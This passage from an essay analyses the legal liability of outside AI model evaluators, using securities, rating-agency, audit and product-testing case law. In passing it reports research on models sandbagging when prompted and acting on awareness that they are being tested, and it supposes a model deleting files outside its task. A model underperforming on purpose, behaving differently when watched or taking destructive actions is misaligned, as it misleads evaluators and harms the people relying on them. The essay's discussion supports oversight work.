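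The weight of a "no evidence" finding also depends on how easy the behaviour is to detect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of models trying this spontaneously. A model that sandbags well would leave little evidence, so a reader can infer less from "no evidence of sandbagging" than from "no evidence of file deletion", even after an equally thorough search.

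Judgements of risk are closer to pure opinion. METR thought Mythos 5 "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) was more hesitant about Claude Mythos 5.2, writing "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Experience may eventually show whether the models could do these things, but METR openly allowed for error in both statements. "Risk is acceptable" is even further from fact, because it depends on how much harm people should tolerate in return for the benefits. But if a standard defines "acceptable" as, say, fewer than one destructive action in 10,000 tasks, E has made a claim that someone can check by counting.

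Certificates are at the other extreme. Omnicare wrote "we believe", and Kagan distinguished such statements from those that express certainty. A certifier who writes "M complies with standard X" leaves out the hedge. If the standard requires a log of every deleted file and M keeps no log, the certificate is false. If the standard requires only "adequate" logs, compliance is more a matter of judgment. METR has avoided claiming compliance for some models. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with thresholds in Anthropic's policies.

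| Statement | Example | Could H prove it false? | How it might mislead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | METR: Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model it had tested could solve | Yes, from the test logs | The test does not measure what its name suggests |
| Estimate with an interval | METR's time horizons | The data and arithmetic, yes; the choice of method, rarely | The interval leaves out a large error that the evaluator knows about |
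| "No evidence" | Anthropic: "found no other cases of similar or worse severity" | Only if the searcher did find some | The search was narrower than readers would assume |
| Judgement of capability | METR: "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" | Seldom, because "likely" allows for error | The evaluator does not believe it, or lacks the basis that readers would expect |
| Judgement of acceptability | "Risk is acceptable" (invented) | No, unless a standard defines "acceptable" | As above |
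| Certificate | "M complies with standard X" (invented) | Usually, if the standard is definite | The certifier checked an older version or only some of the requirements |

E's statement that it found "no sign" of M taking destructive actions outside its task belongs with the "no evidence" statements. To prove it false outright, H would need records showing that E had found such a sign. Otherwise, H must rely on what E left out.

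### What E leaves out

An omission claim is hard to win. According to the law firm White & Case, a plaintiff must identify particular facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge, and a court will read the opinion together with its hedges and disclaimers. An opinion also does not mislead merely because the speaker left out a fact that pointed the other way. If one of E's ten testers thought M unreliable and the other nine disagreed, E could probably leave out the one tester's view. But E would have to disclose that it had tested an older version of M, because H would assume otherwise.

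Access to the model is an important part of the basis for an evaluator's opinion. METR reported that it tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days, using an API (an interface that lets outside software query a model). In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it had relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It also disclosed that its agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

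A reader of these sentences cannot easily claim to have expected more. Suppose instead that E called its report "an independent evaluation of M" and did not mention that D had supplied most of the evidence and edited the text. A hospital would take that description to mean that E had done its own testing and written its own conclusions. E would probably lose the defence because of this omission.

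E's earlier public statements might also be used against it. Apollo Research has written that current external access is "insufficient for meaningful safety assessments". An evaluator that holds this view and tests with the same limited access could hardly publish a confident judgement of safety without repeating the warning.

The length of testing is less clear-cut because AI evaluation has few settled customs, so a court would struggle to decide whether a hospital expects 10 days of testing or 100. If E writes that it tested M for 10 days, H has little ground for complaint. If E does not give a number, whether the report misleads depends on its other wording. "Extensive testing" would probably be misleading after 10 days, but "preliminary evaluation", METR's phrase for its work on Opus 5.5, would not. Skipping half of the planned tests is an easier case. If the report describes a plan of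 50 tests without mentioning that E ran only 25, readers will assume that E ran them all.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. H wants to know how M will behave on its wards, where nobody is testing it, but E can only report how M behaved in tests that M may have recognised as tests.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models act on such a suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to score transcripts of its own behavioural audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. E's results would be too favourable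 if a model became more careful when it suspected a test, but might be too unfavourable if it treated the test as a harmless game.

Suppose M took no destructive actions in 1,000 of E's tests, but considered in 960 of them that it might be in a test. E's sentence that it found "no sign" of destructive actions is still true. But if E concludes that M is unlikely to delete files in a hospital, it assumes that M behaves similarly outside tests, and E has direct evidence that this assumption may be wrong. A court could treat that evidence as just another contrary fact that E may leave out. The better view is that it affects the basis for the whole conclusion, and that H would want to know it. H's case would be strongest if E had also seen M become more careful whenever it suspected a test.

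If E never checked for awareness, H would have to argue that readers expect evaluators to check. That argument has become easier since Anthropic published its own figures, but a court might prefer to ask whether E was careless. E could protect itself by reporting the figure and stating that it did not measure how awareness affected M's behaviour. D might then be less keen to show the report to hospitals.

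D could also create an omission by redacting one of E's caveats. If E signs off the shortened report as its own, it can't easily blame D for what is missing. E could at least insist on marking the redaction and stating whether the missing passage would weaken the conclusion.

### How publication, payment and mandates would matter

In the rating agency cases, wide publication strengthened the constitutional defence. Tone, who writes for the free speech organisation FIRE, describes a case that might help E in a similar way. Two people who foraged using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that the book had led them to think were safe. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Tone quotes the law professor Jane Bambauer, who writes that courts tend to treat generally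 available speech as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some kind of warranty.

E would like a court to treat its report like the mushroom book. However, the foragers sued a publisher over a general guide, whereas E tested a particular model and reported its own findings. If E issues a certificate, H can also argue that the certificate is the warranty Bambauer had in mind.

If E instead sends its report only to H, E probably gets less constitutional protection. The court would also ask what H in particular would have understood, rather than an ordinary member of the public. This could help E if H had its own AI specialists and they received the full test logs. It could hurt E if E knew that H planned to give M control of H's servers but did not tell H that it had never tested M in that role. Whether E owes H a duty of care is a separate question.

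A paid opinion is still an opinion, and a judgement that D bought for $2 million may be just as sincere as one that E gave away. But many readers would want to know about the payment, and E would mislead them if it hid the fee while calling itself independent. A bonus for a favourable report would be worse, because H could use it as evidence that E did not believe what it wrote. That is the first of Kagan's three ways, and the one that most weakens a claim of honest opinion.

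A legal mandate to audit would probably weaken the defence. Omnicare's statements appeared in a document it had to file before selling shares to the public, and Congress had made companies liable for misleading statements in such documents. If a law likewise required D to obtain an audit before selling M, readers would expect E to have done everything the law required, so any undisclosed gap would mislead them. The law would probably also define what E had to check, so H could test E's finding that M is "safe" against those requirements instead of having to dispute a loose judgement. The voluntary White House accord creates no such mandate.

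### Claims precise enough to disprove

Evaluators and researchers have proposed several ways to make evaluation reports more precise. These changes would also make the reports easier to disprove, because a reader could compare what an evaluator claimed to have done with what it actually did.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which of four AI Assurance Levels each audit reached. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. If E claims the second level but relied on D's statements for almost everything, H can prove that claim false without proving anything about M's safety. If E claims only the first level, it has warned H that much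 of the evidence came from D.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state their assumptions and conditions explicitly, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. An expiry condition would help E if H kept relying on the report after D had updated M, but would hurt E if E had promised to withdraw outdated findings and forgot to do so.

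*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting the context of an evaluation. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also gives their justifications, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, giving each item between 0 and 2 points. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. None of the reports by METR, Apollo Research or AISI scored any points for integrity.

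These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, but they suggest that evaluators often left out the facts that would matter most in an omission claim. METR's recent notes on payment and editing are a clear improvement that other evaluators could easily copy.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the AEF-1 standard, which covers the conditions in which evaluators work. Evaluators need at least the ability to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, transparent methods, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. An evaluator who claims to meet AEF-1 is therefore making several factual claims. Some are easy to check, such as whether E could query M freely, but whether E had "enough time" is partly a matter of opinion.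 A contract that let D rewrite E's conclusions would be hard to reconcile with E's control over their presentation, but one that let D suggest edits and left the final decision to E might be acceptable.

Even an evaluator that worries only about lawsuits has a reason to include this detail. If E writes "version 3 of M deleted no files in 1,000 tests over 10 days, and we did not test it with control of servers", H can check every part of the sentence. If it is accurate, H will struggle to argue that E misled it about a failure on the servers. H would find "M appears reasonably safe" very hard to prove false, but because that sentence states no limits, H could still argue about everything a reasonable hospital would have assumed, including that E tested the current version, had proper access and ran the tests it planned.

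## Claims by developers over unfavourable findings

Suppose instead that E reports that M deleted files outside its task in 31 of 1,000 tests, and H cancels its $300 million contract with D. D now has a motive to sue E, and far more money than E has. A suit by D would be much closer to the facts of *Sullivan* than a suit by H, because the opinion defence would be protecting a critic from the company it criticised.

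### What D would have to prove

To win a defamation claim, a developer must show that the evaluator told others something false that damaged the developer's reputation, and that the evaluator was at fault. "The model deletes files" criticises a product, but "the developer hid the fact that the model deletes files" accuses the developer of dishonesty and is more likely to count as defamation. A private company may need to prove only that the evaluator was careless. But a court would probably treat a leading developer as a public figure in debates about its models' safety, so the developer would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

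Product disparagement covers false statements that hurt sales. Under the *Restatement*, D must prove that the statement was false, that E knew this or was reckless about it, that E intended or should have foreseen the harm, and that D lost money as a result. H's cancelled contract would satisfy the last requirement. If E merely miscounted the 31 tests, D would lose even if it proved the number false. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness comes from ordinary tort law, so it would protect E even if the Constitution did not.

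A claim for breach of confidentiality is more dangerous, because truth is no defence. D needs to show only that E made a binding promise, broke it and caused a loss. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after their reporters promised him anonymity, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not exempt the newspapers from the ordinary law on broken promises. If E had agreed to publish nothing without D's approval, publishing even an accurate report without it could be a breach.

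D could also sue for breach of its terms of service, but might struggle to recover its lost sales that way. The social media company X brought such a claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the platform for critical reports, and sought compensation for the advertisers who left. In 2024 a federal trial judge dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the nonprofit's speech and could not use a contract claim to avoid the requirements of defamation law. X appealed.

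D might also sue under computer-access law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or entering parts of it that are off limits. To sue under it, a company usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate, because he was entitled to use the database even though he misused the information. E is therefore probably safe if it tests M through an ordinary paid account and publishes the results against D's wishes. E would be at more risk if D closed the account and E returned under a false name, or if an E employee working inside D opened files that were off limits.

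### Loudspeakers, a small SUV and security software

In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the nonprofit Consumers Union, reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued for disparagement. The trial judge found that the sound had moved along the wall between the speakers, did not believe the engineer who said he had meant this by "about the room", and awarded Bose about $115,000.

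An appeals court reversed the award, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), 14 years after the review. It held that the engineer's unconvincing explanation did not prove he had known his words were false when he wrote them. The Court also required appeal judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge. It did not decide whether disparagement claims always require actual malice, because the parties had not disputed the point.

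Suzuki's case was stronger. In 1988 Consumers Union rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped in an emergency turn. The Samurai had stayed upright through dozens of runs on the usual course before Consumers Union changed the course. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine repeated its criticism. The trial judge ended the case for lack of actual malice, but in 2002 a divided appeals court revived it, ruling that a jury could find that the testers had rigged the test. The parties settled in 2004. Consumers Union did not pay or retract anything, but it stated that it had never meant to imply that the Samurai easily rolled over in routine driving.

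This case should worry AI evaluators, because they routinely change a test until the model fails. If M behaves well under simple prompts, a good tester tries harder ones. E can defend this as a search for weaknesses, provided it reports the earlier runs and doesn't present the final failure rate as typical.

In February 2017 CrowdStrike, a security software company, sued NSS Labs, a testing firm, and asked a federal court in Delaware to stop it from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon product. CrowdStrike alleged that NSS had obtained Falcon through a reseller, in breach of terms that barred such testing. The judge refused to block publication, and NSS gave Falcon a "Caution" rating. In 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, other vendors and an industry standards body, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent testing.

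NSS and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS withdrew its results for Falcon, admitting that the tests were incomplete, that it had not configured the product properly and that the results were inaccurate. No court decided whether the tests had been careless. The retraction may have been an honest correction, a concession to end an expensive lawsuit, or both, so buyers of security software could not know how reliable the withdrawn results had been. NSS closed in October 2020, citing the pandemic.

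### Ending weak suits early

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, aims to silence a critic through the cost of defending against it. Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts dismiss weak suits over speech early. The rating agencies invoked California's law against CalPERS. Under that law, E would first have to show that D's claim arises from speech on a public issue, and D would then need evidence that the claim has at least minimal merit. The demands for documents and testimony that make lawsuits expensive mostly stop while the judge decides, and if D fails, it pays E's legal fees.

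Publication also affects an evaluator's protection. DoubleVerify sold advertisers confidential reports that classified websites, and FilmOn, a video company, sued over labels linking its sites to adult content and copyright infringement. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that the anti-SLAPP law did not cover the reports, because DoubleVerify had written them for paying clients' private use and they did not contribute to public debate. E would be much better protected if it published a report on its website than if it sold the same report privately to ten hospitals.

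Congress has not passed a federal version of these laws, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the states' versions. Even where these laws apply, a claim like Suzuki's, with real evidence of a rigged test, would survive. Many contract claims would too, since D may need to show only a signed confidentiality agreement and a published secret.

### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

A developer can also stop criticism without suing, by closing the tester's account. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access as well as facing legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second is a technical promise not to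 suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep the developer from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could vouch for researchers, or the developer could offer a transparent appeals process.

When the proposal appeared, OpenAI's promise not to sue security researchers already covered some research on model safety, and Cohere permitted adversarial testing if the tester disclosed vulnerabilities appropriately. Neither policy guaranteed that critics could keep their accounts. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have made their most detailed concessions to evaluators they selected, such as METR or Apollo Research. Those concessions don't help a graduate student who finds the same flaw uninvited.

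### What embedded evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. One person told Reuters that the information a company considers secret can overlap with evidence about a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

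*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but a delay past M's release would leave H without a warning when it needed one.

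METR's terms with Anthropic improved during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The new agreement has no veto. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic said it could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

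However, in its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR described a much wider right, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic used this right heavily. METR was still able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI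 some control over what may be the most damaging evidence, an employee's statement that contradicts the official account.

The opinion defence would do little for an evaluator that broke these terms, since the developer would be suing over a broken promise. Someone other than the developer should settle disputes about secrecy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that confidentiality rules should not let companies suppress material findings. They propose an arbitration authority with binding powers over access to information, and a separate expert panel for technical disputes about findings. Under their proposal, unresolved disagreements would stay visible in the record. The regulator would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of the result, its scope and its limits. The arbitrator could also rule on redactions, so E would not have to choose between accepting a bad redaction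 and risking a lawsuit.

### Would abolishing the defence make evaluators timid?

Defenders of a broad opinion defence can argue that without it, evaluators would be afraid to criticise developers. Suppose that anyone harmed by a careless report could sue, and that E is 90% sure M deletes files. If E publishes and is wrong, D will almost certainly sue for the $300 million it lost. If E softens the report to "no clear sign", H can sue only if M later fails, and H must then prove that the report caused its loss and that E owed it a duty of care. E could not pay either claim, so the likelihood of being sued matters more to it than the amount. The safest course for E would be to write something vague and favourable, even though H needs a clear warning.

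This is a good argument against abolishing the defence for every claim, but it does not show that E needs the same protection against H. The law could require D to prove actual malice while allowing H to recover for carelessness. The rating agency cases already tend to follow this pattern. Compuware and the Colorado school district lost their suits over unfavourable assessments, while claims by investors who had relied on favourable ones progressed further. In any case, a state could not remove E's First Amendment protection against D's suits.

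Reforms based only on the type of speech risk helping developers sue over unfavourable findings. If courts adopted Carr's view that ratings are at most commercial speech, and extended it to AI evaluations, D could use that ruling as easily as H. A licence that made verifiers liable to "any person harmed by a careless report" would have the same flaw. The liability should cover only losses from relying on a favourable finding. That limit would also treat D fairly as a customer. If D put M on its own servers because of E's careless false pass and lost its data, its complaint would be much like H's, and D should not need to prove actual malice.

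D is better placed than H to protect itself, because it knows its own model, can publish a rebuttal, and can ask for corrections before the report appears. One objection is that E would then have a reason to fail every model, since a false pass could bankrupt it and a careless false alarm would not make it liable. The NSS retraction shows that unfavourable tests can be badly wrong. But few developers would hire an evaluator that failed every model, and E would still be liable for a rigged test under the actual malice standard.

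That commercial pressure can also make evaluators too gentle, whatever protection the law gives opinions. METR has published criticism. When it rejected Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6, it recommended its original review to readers over a version updated for Anthropic's planned changes. But in its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with developers had affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also let any company leave the exercise silently until that company had approved the use of its private information.

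METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice. Still, METR showed this caution without anyone having to threaten a lawsuit. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, and winning a defamation case would not restore the evaluator's access. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, and let the developer end it early only for a serious breach, would do more to keep the evaluator candid than a stronger opinion defence.

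## When an evaluator owes care to people who did not hire it

If a court rejected E's opinion defence, H and P would still have to win an ordinary negligence case. Each would have to prove that E owed them a duty of care, that E was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The Ohio pension funds that sued the rating agencies over mortgage securities failed to establish a duty of care. H's and P's cases also differ most on duty, because courts protect strangers from injury much more readily than from financial loss.

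### A rubber importer's balance sheet

The leading American case on financial loss concerns an audit. In 1924, the accountants Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern, a rubber importer, that showed a net worth of more than $1 million. The company was insolvent. One of its employees had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger, and a junior accountant had added them to the total, assuming someone would check them later, but nobody did. A finance company, Ultramares, relied on the certificate to lend Stern money, lost it when Stern went bankrupt, and won a jury verdict of $187,576 against the accountants for negligence.

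Cardozo (1931), writing for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, threw out that verdict. He accepted that the jury could find the audit careless, but the accountants had given Stern 32 certified copies without knowing who would see them. If they owed care to every reader, a single slip could mean "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In an earlier case, a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for their mistake because informing the buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction". Cardozo distinguished Touche's audit because it was mainly for Stern's own use.

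Although the ruling is known for protecting auditors, Cardozo also ordered a new trial for fraud. The accountants had certified, as a fact they knew, that the balance sheet matched the company's books, and a jury might find that they had never looked. Someone who claims knowledge they do not have can commit fraud even if they believe what they say. The accountants replied that they had checked a sample of about 200 invoices. Cardozo thought sampling was probably enough for routine entries, but not for a suspicious entry with no support in the other books. E would make the same mistake if it certified that it had tested the version of M on sale without checking which version D had supplied.

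Almost half the American states now follow a somewhat wider rule, section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It makes a professional who carelessly supplies false information for business use liable for financial loss on two conditions. The person who lost money must belong to a limited group that the professional meant to inform, or knew the client meant to inform, though the professional need not know the members' names. The person must also have relied on the information in the transaction the professional had in mind, or a very similar one.

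*Economic Harm*, a chapter from a law casebook, illustrates the rule with bank loans. If a company tells its auditor that it wants a $50,000 loan from some bank, the auditor owes a duty of care to whichever bank makes the loan. If the company names Bank B but secretly takes the audit to Bank A, the auditor owes Bank A no duty of care. The auditor also owes Bank B no duty if Bank B buys a $250,000 stake in the company instead of lending to it.

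The same chapter reprints *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), in which Massachusetts's highest court adopted section 552. Nycal paid $34 million in cash and shares for a controlling stake in a company that KPMG audited, and the company later went bankrupt. The court held that KPMG owed Nycal no duty because it had prepared the audit for the annual report and learned of the sale only a few days before it closed. Justice Greaney added that the rule would not excuse an auditor who deliberately avoided finding out who would rely on its work.

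New York still has a stricter test, which requires the auditor to have done something that links it to the relying party and shows that it understood the party was relying on its work. In a 1992 case, a lender telephoned the auditor before the report was final and was told, at most, that the audit had found no problems. The court held that the call created no duty, because otherwise every lender could insure its loans just by calling the auditor. New Jersey used to let any foreseeable reader sue, but a 1995 statute brought it closer to New York's position.

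### A banker's reference and a takeover

English law reached a similar result by different reasoning. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client, Easipower, could pay its bills. Easipower's bankers replied, through the agency's own bank, that Easipower was creditworthy for its ordinary business. Easipower then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a person with special skill who takes on responsibility for advice can owe a duty of care to a stranger who reasonably relies on it. But the agency lost its case because the bankers had given their reference "without responsibility".

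*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) limited the principle. Caparo bought shares in an electronics company and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that allegedly showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords asked whether the loss was foreseeable, whether the auditor and Caparo had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty of care would be fair, just and reasonable. It found no duty because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company's managers, not to help investors decide whether to buy shares. British courts have since said that judges should usually reason from earlier cases instead of asking all three questions about every new claim, but the purpose of a statement still matters a great deal.

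Under these cases, E's contract with D is important evidence. H's position resembles Caparo's if D commissioned the report to improve its own safeguards and later passed it to H's sales contact. It is closer to that of the buyer of the beans if the contract describes the report as "for hospitals considering M".

### Thirteen councils and a AAA rating

An Australian court entered judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct, going further than any of the American courts that heard investors' claims against rating agencies. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the judgment as probably the first of its kind.

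In 2006, the bank ABN Amro created notes that were in effect a bet on two indices of the cost of insuring companies' debts against default. The bet could be up to 15 times what investors had put in, and it was designed to grow after losses. ABN Amro compared this to a gambler doubling the bet after losing. If the bet went badly enough, the notes would close and investors would lose about 90% of their money.

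Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, traced how these notes got S&P's highest grade. For a AAA rating, the notes had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulated futures. The result depended heavily on volatility, or how sharply the indices moved. ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that volatility had averaged 15%. The true figure was about 28%, which S&P could easily have calculated but did not. S&P also assumed one year in which the market would charge unusually little for default risk. With two such years, the notes would have missed the AAA threshold, and Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one.

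By October 2006, S&P had decided that it should assume volatility of 25%. It nevertheless gave a AAA rating to the batch of notes that would be sold on to local councils, without running the model, because it treated the batch as a copy of an earlier one. If it had run the model at 25%, the notes would have failed. A senior analyst wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model!" Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of the notes through a dealer, Local Government Financial Services. The notes collapsed in 2008, and the councils got back less than a tenth of their money.

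On appeal, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but denied that it owed the councils a duty of care. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) sets out its main arguments. S&P invoked Cardozo's worry about liability to an indeterminate class, since almost anyone could read its ratings. The judges answered that the duty covered only people who bought these notes. S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so it could work out that there would be at most 80 investors. S&P also argued that the councils could have protected themselves. But according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), the rating was the only information available on the notes' creditworthiness, and the councils had no means of checking it. Finally, S&P had no contract with the councils.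 The judges thought this unimportant because ABN Amro had hired S&P to pass the rating on to investors.

The duty is only to take reasonable care in forming the opinion, so it does not turn predictions into guarantees, despite S&P's complaint that it would. As De Bruyne (2016) explains in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, the court accepted that a rating is an opinion, but it held that an agency giving a AAA grade also tells investors that it has reasonable grounds for that grade. A careful agency that gave the notes AAA and turned out to be wrong would not have been liable to the councils.

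Other courts may not follow this decision. Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would, because sophisticated investors ought to judge the risk of default themselves or pay an adviser who can. In *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, CMS similarly expects claimants who can assess a risk themselves to find it much harder to establish a duty. E would point out that H is a large organisation with its own technical staff. H's best reply is that its staff could do little to assess M from the sales brochure D gave H, whereas D let E test M before release.

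De Bruyne finds a similar pattern in American negligent misrepresentation cases, where investors are more likely to succeed if the agency prepared its rating for a select group. Small circulation therefore makes a duty of care more likely, as well as weakening E's constitutional defence.

### A pair of shoes and a fire extinguisher

Cardozo's limits apply differently when someone is hurt. In 1966, a Californian bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped on her kitchen floor while wearing them and was badly injured. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, charged for the use of the seal and told readers it had satisfied itself that such products were "good ones". The buyer alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

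Ault (1969), in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp*, allowed Hanberry's negligence claim over shoes that carried Hearst's seal to proceed. Hearst had to take ordinary care in awarding the seal because it had lent its reputation to the shoes, for money, to persuade people to buy them. Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion, but Ault held that a supposedly disinterested expert with special information can be liable for careless opinions as well as careless statements of fact. Ault refused to make Hearst liable without proof of carelessness, because the seal implied only that Hearst had tested samples, and one pair might have had a manufacturing defect. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, likewise argues against strict liability (liability without fault) for those who check AI systems.

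Later California courts have kept the *Hanberry* rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the court dismissed a claim over a product that a magazine had advertised but not endorsed. In a 2021 case, a shopper complained that a label wrongly certified chickens as humanely raised. As the law firm Severson explains, she could not rely on *Hanberry* because she had suffered no physical injury. That left her with section 552, which protects only a limited group of people.

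Unlike the shoe buyer, who had seen the seal, P never saw E's report. P's position is closer to that of Allen Hempstead, who was helping to put out a fire at a Virginia apartment building in 1963 when a co-worker's fire extinguisher exploded. Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit testing organisation with which Hempstead had no dealings, had listed that type of extinguisher as meeting its standards, and the county's fire code allowed officials to rely on such listings.

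Steel (1967), in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation*, could find no earlier decision on whether a testing company owed care to someone in that position. Steel turned to section 324A of the *Restatement*, which covers anyone who undertakes a service for another that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If they perform it carelessly, they are liable for physical harm in any of three situations:

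- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on their work.

Steel relied on the first situation, reasoning that a careful check would have made Hempstead safer, and sent the case to trial. At trial, the laboratory could still argue that the design it had approved was sound and that the manufacturer had joined the metal parts badly.

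Steel's reasoning on risk is open to doubt. Almost any careless inspection leaves people less safe than a careful one would, so under that reasoning the first condition excludes hardly anyone. A federal appeals court took a stricter view in *Patentas v. United States* (1982), which concerned a Coast Guard inspection of a tanker that exploded. The court required the inspector to have made the situation worse, not merely failed to improve it.

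P doesn't need Steel's reading. If H skipped its own tests because it trusted E's report, H's reliance led to P's injury, which is the third situation. Section 311 of the *Restatement*, which Ault quoted, fits even better. Under it, a person who carelessly gives someone false information is liable for physical harm to anyone they should expect that recipient to endanger by acting on it. A hospital that deploys a destructive model endangers its patients, so E would owe P a duty if E should have expected hospitals to act on the report. E's best defence would be that it had tested a general-purpose model and had no reason to expect anyone to connect it to hospital equipment.

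### The inspectors of ships

Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships against technical rules and issue certificates. Shipowners choose and pay them, and usually can't get insurance without a certificate. As with E, the fee is tiny compared with the damage a bad certificate can lead to.

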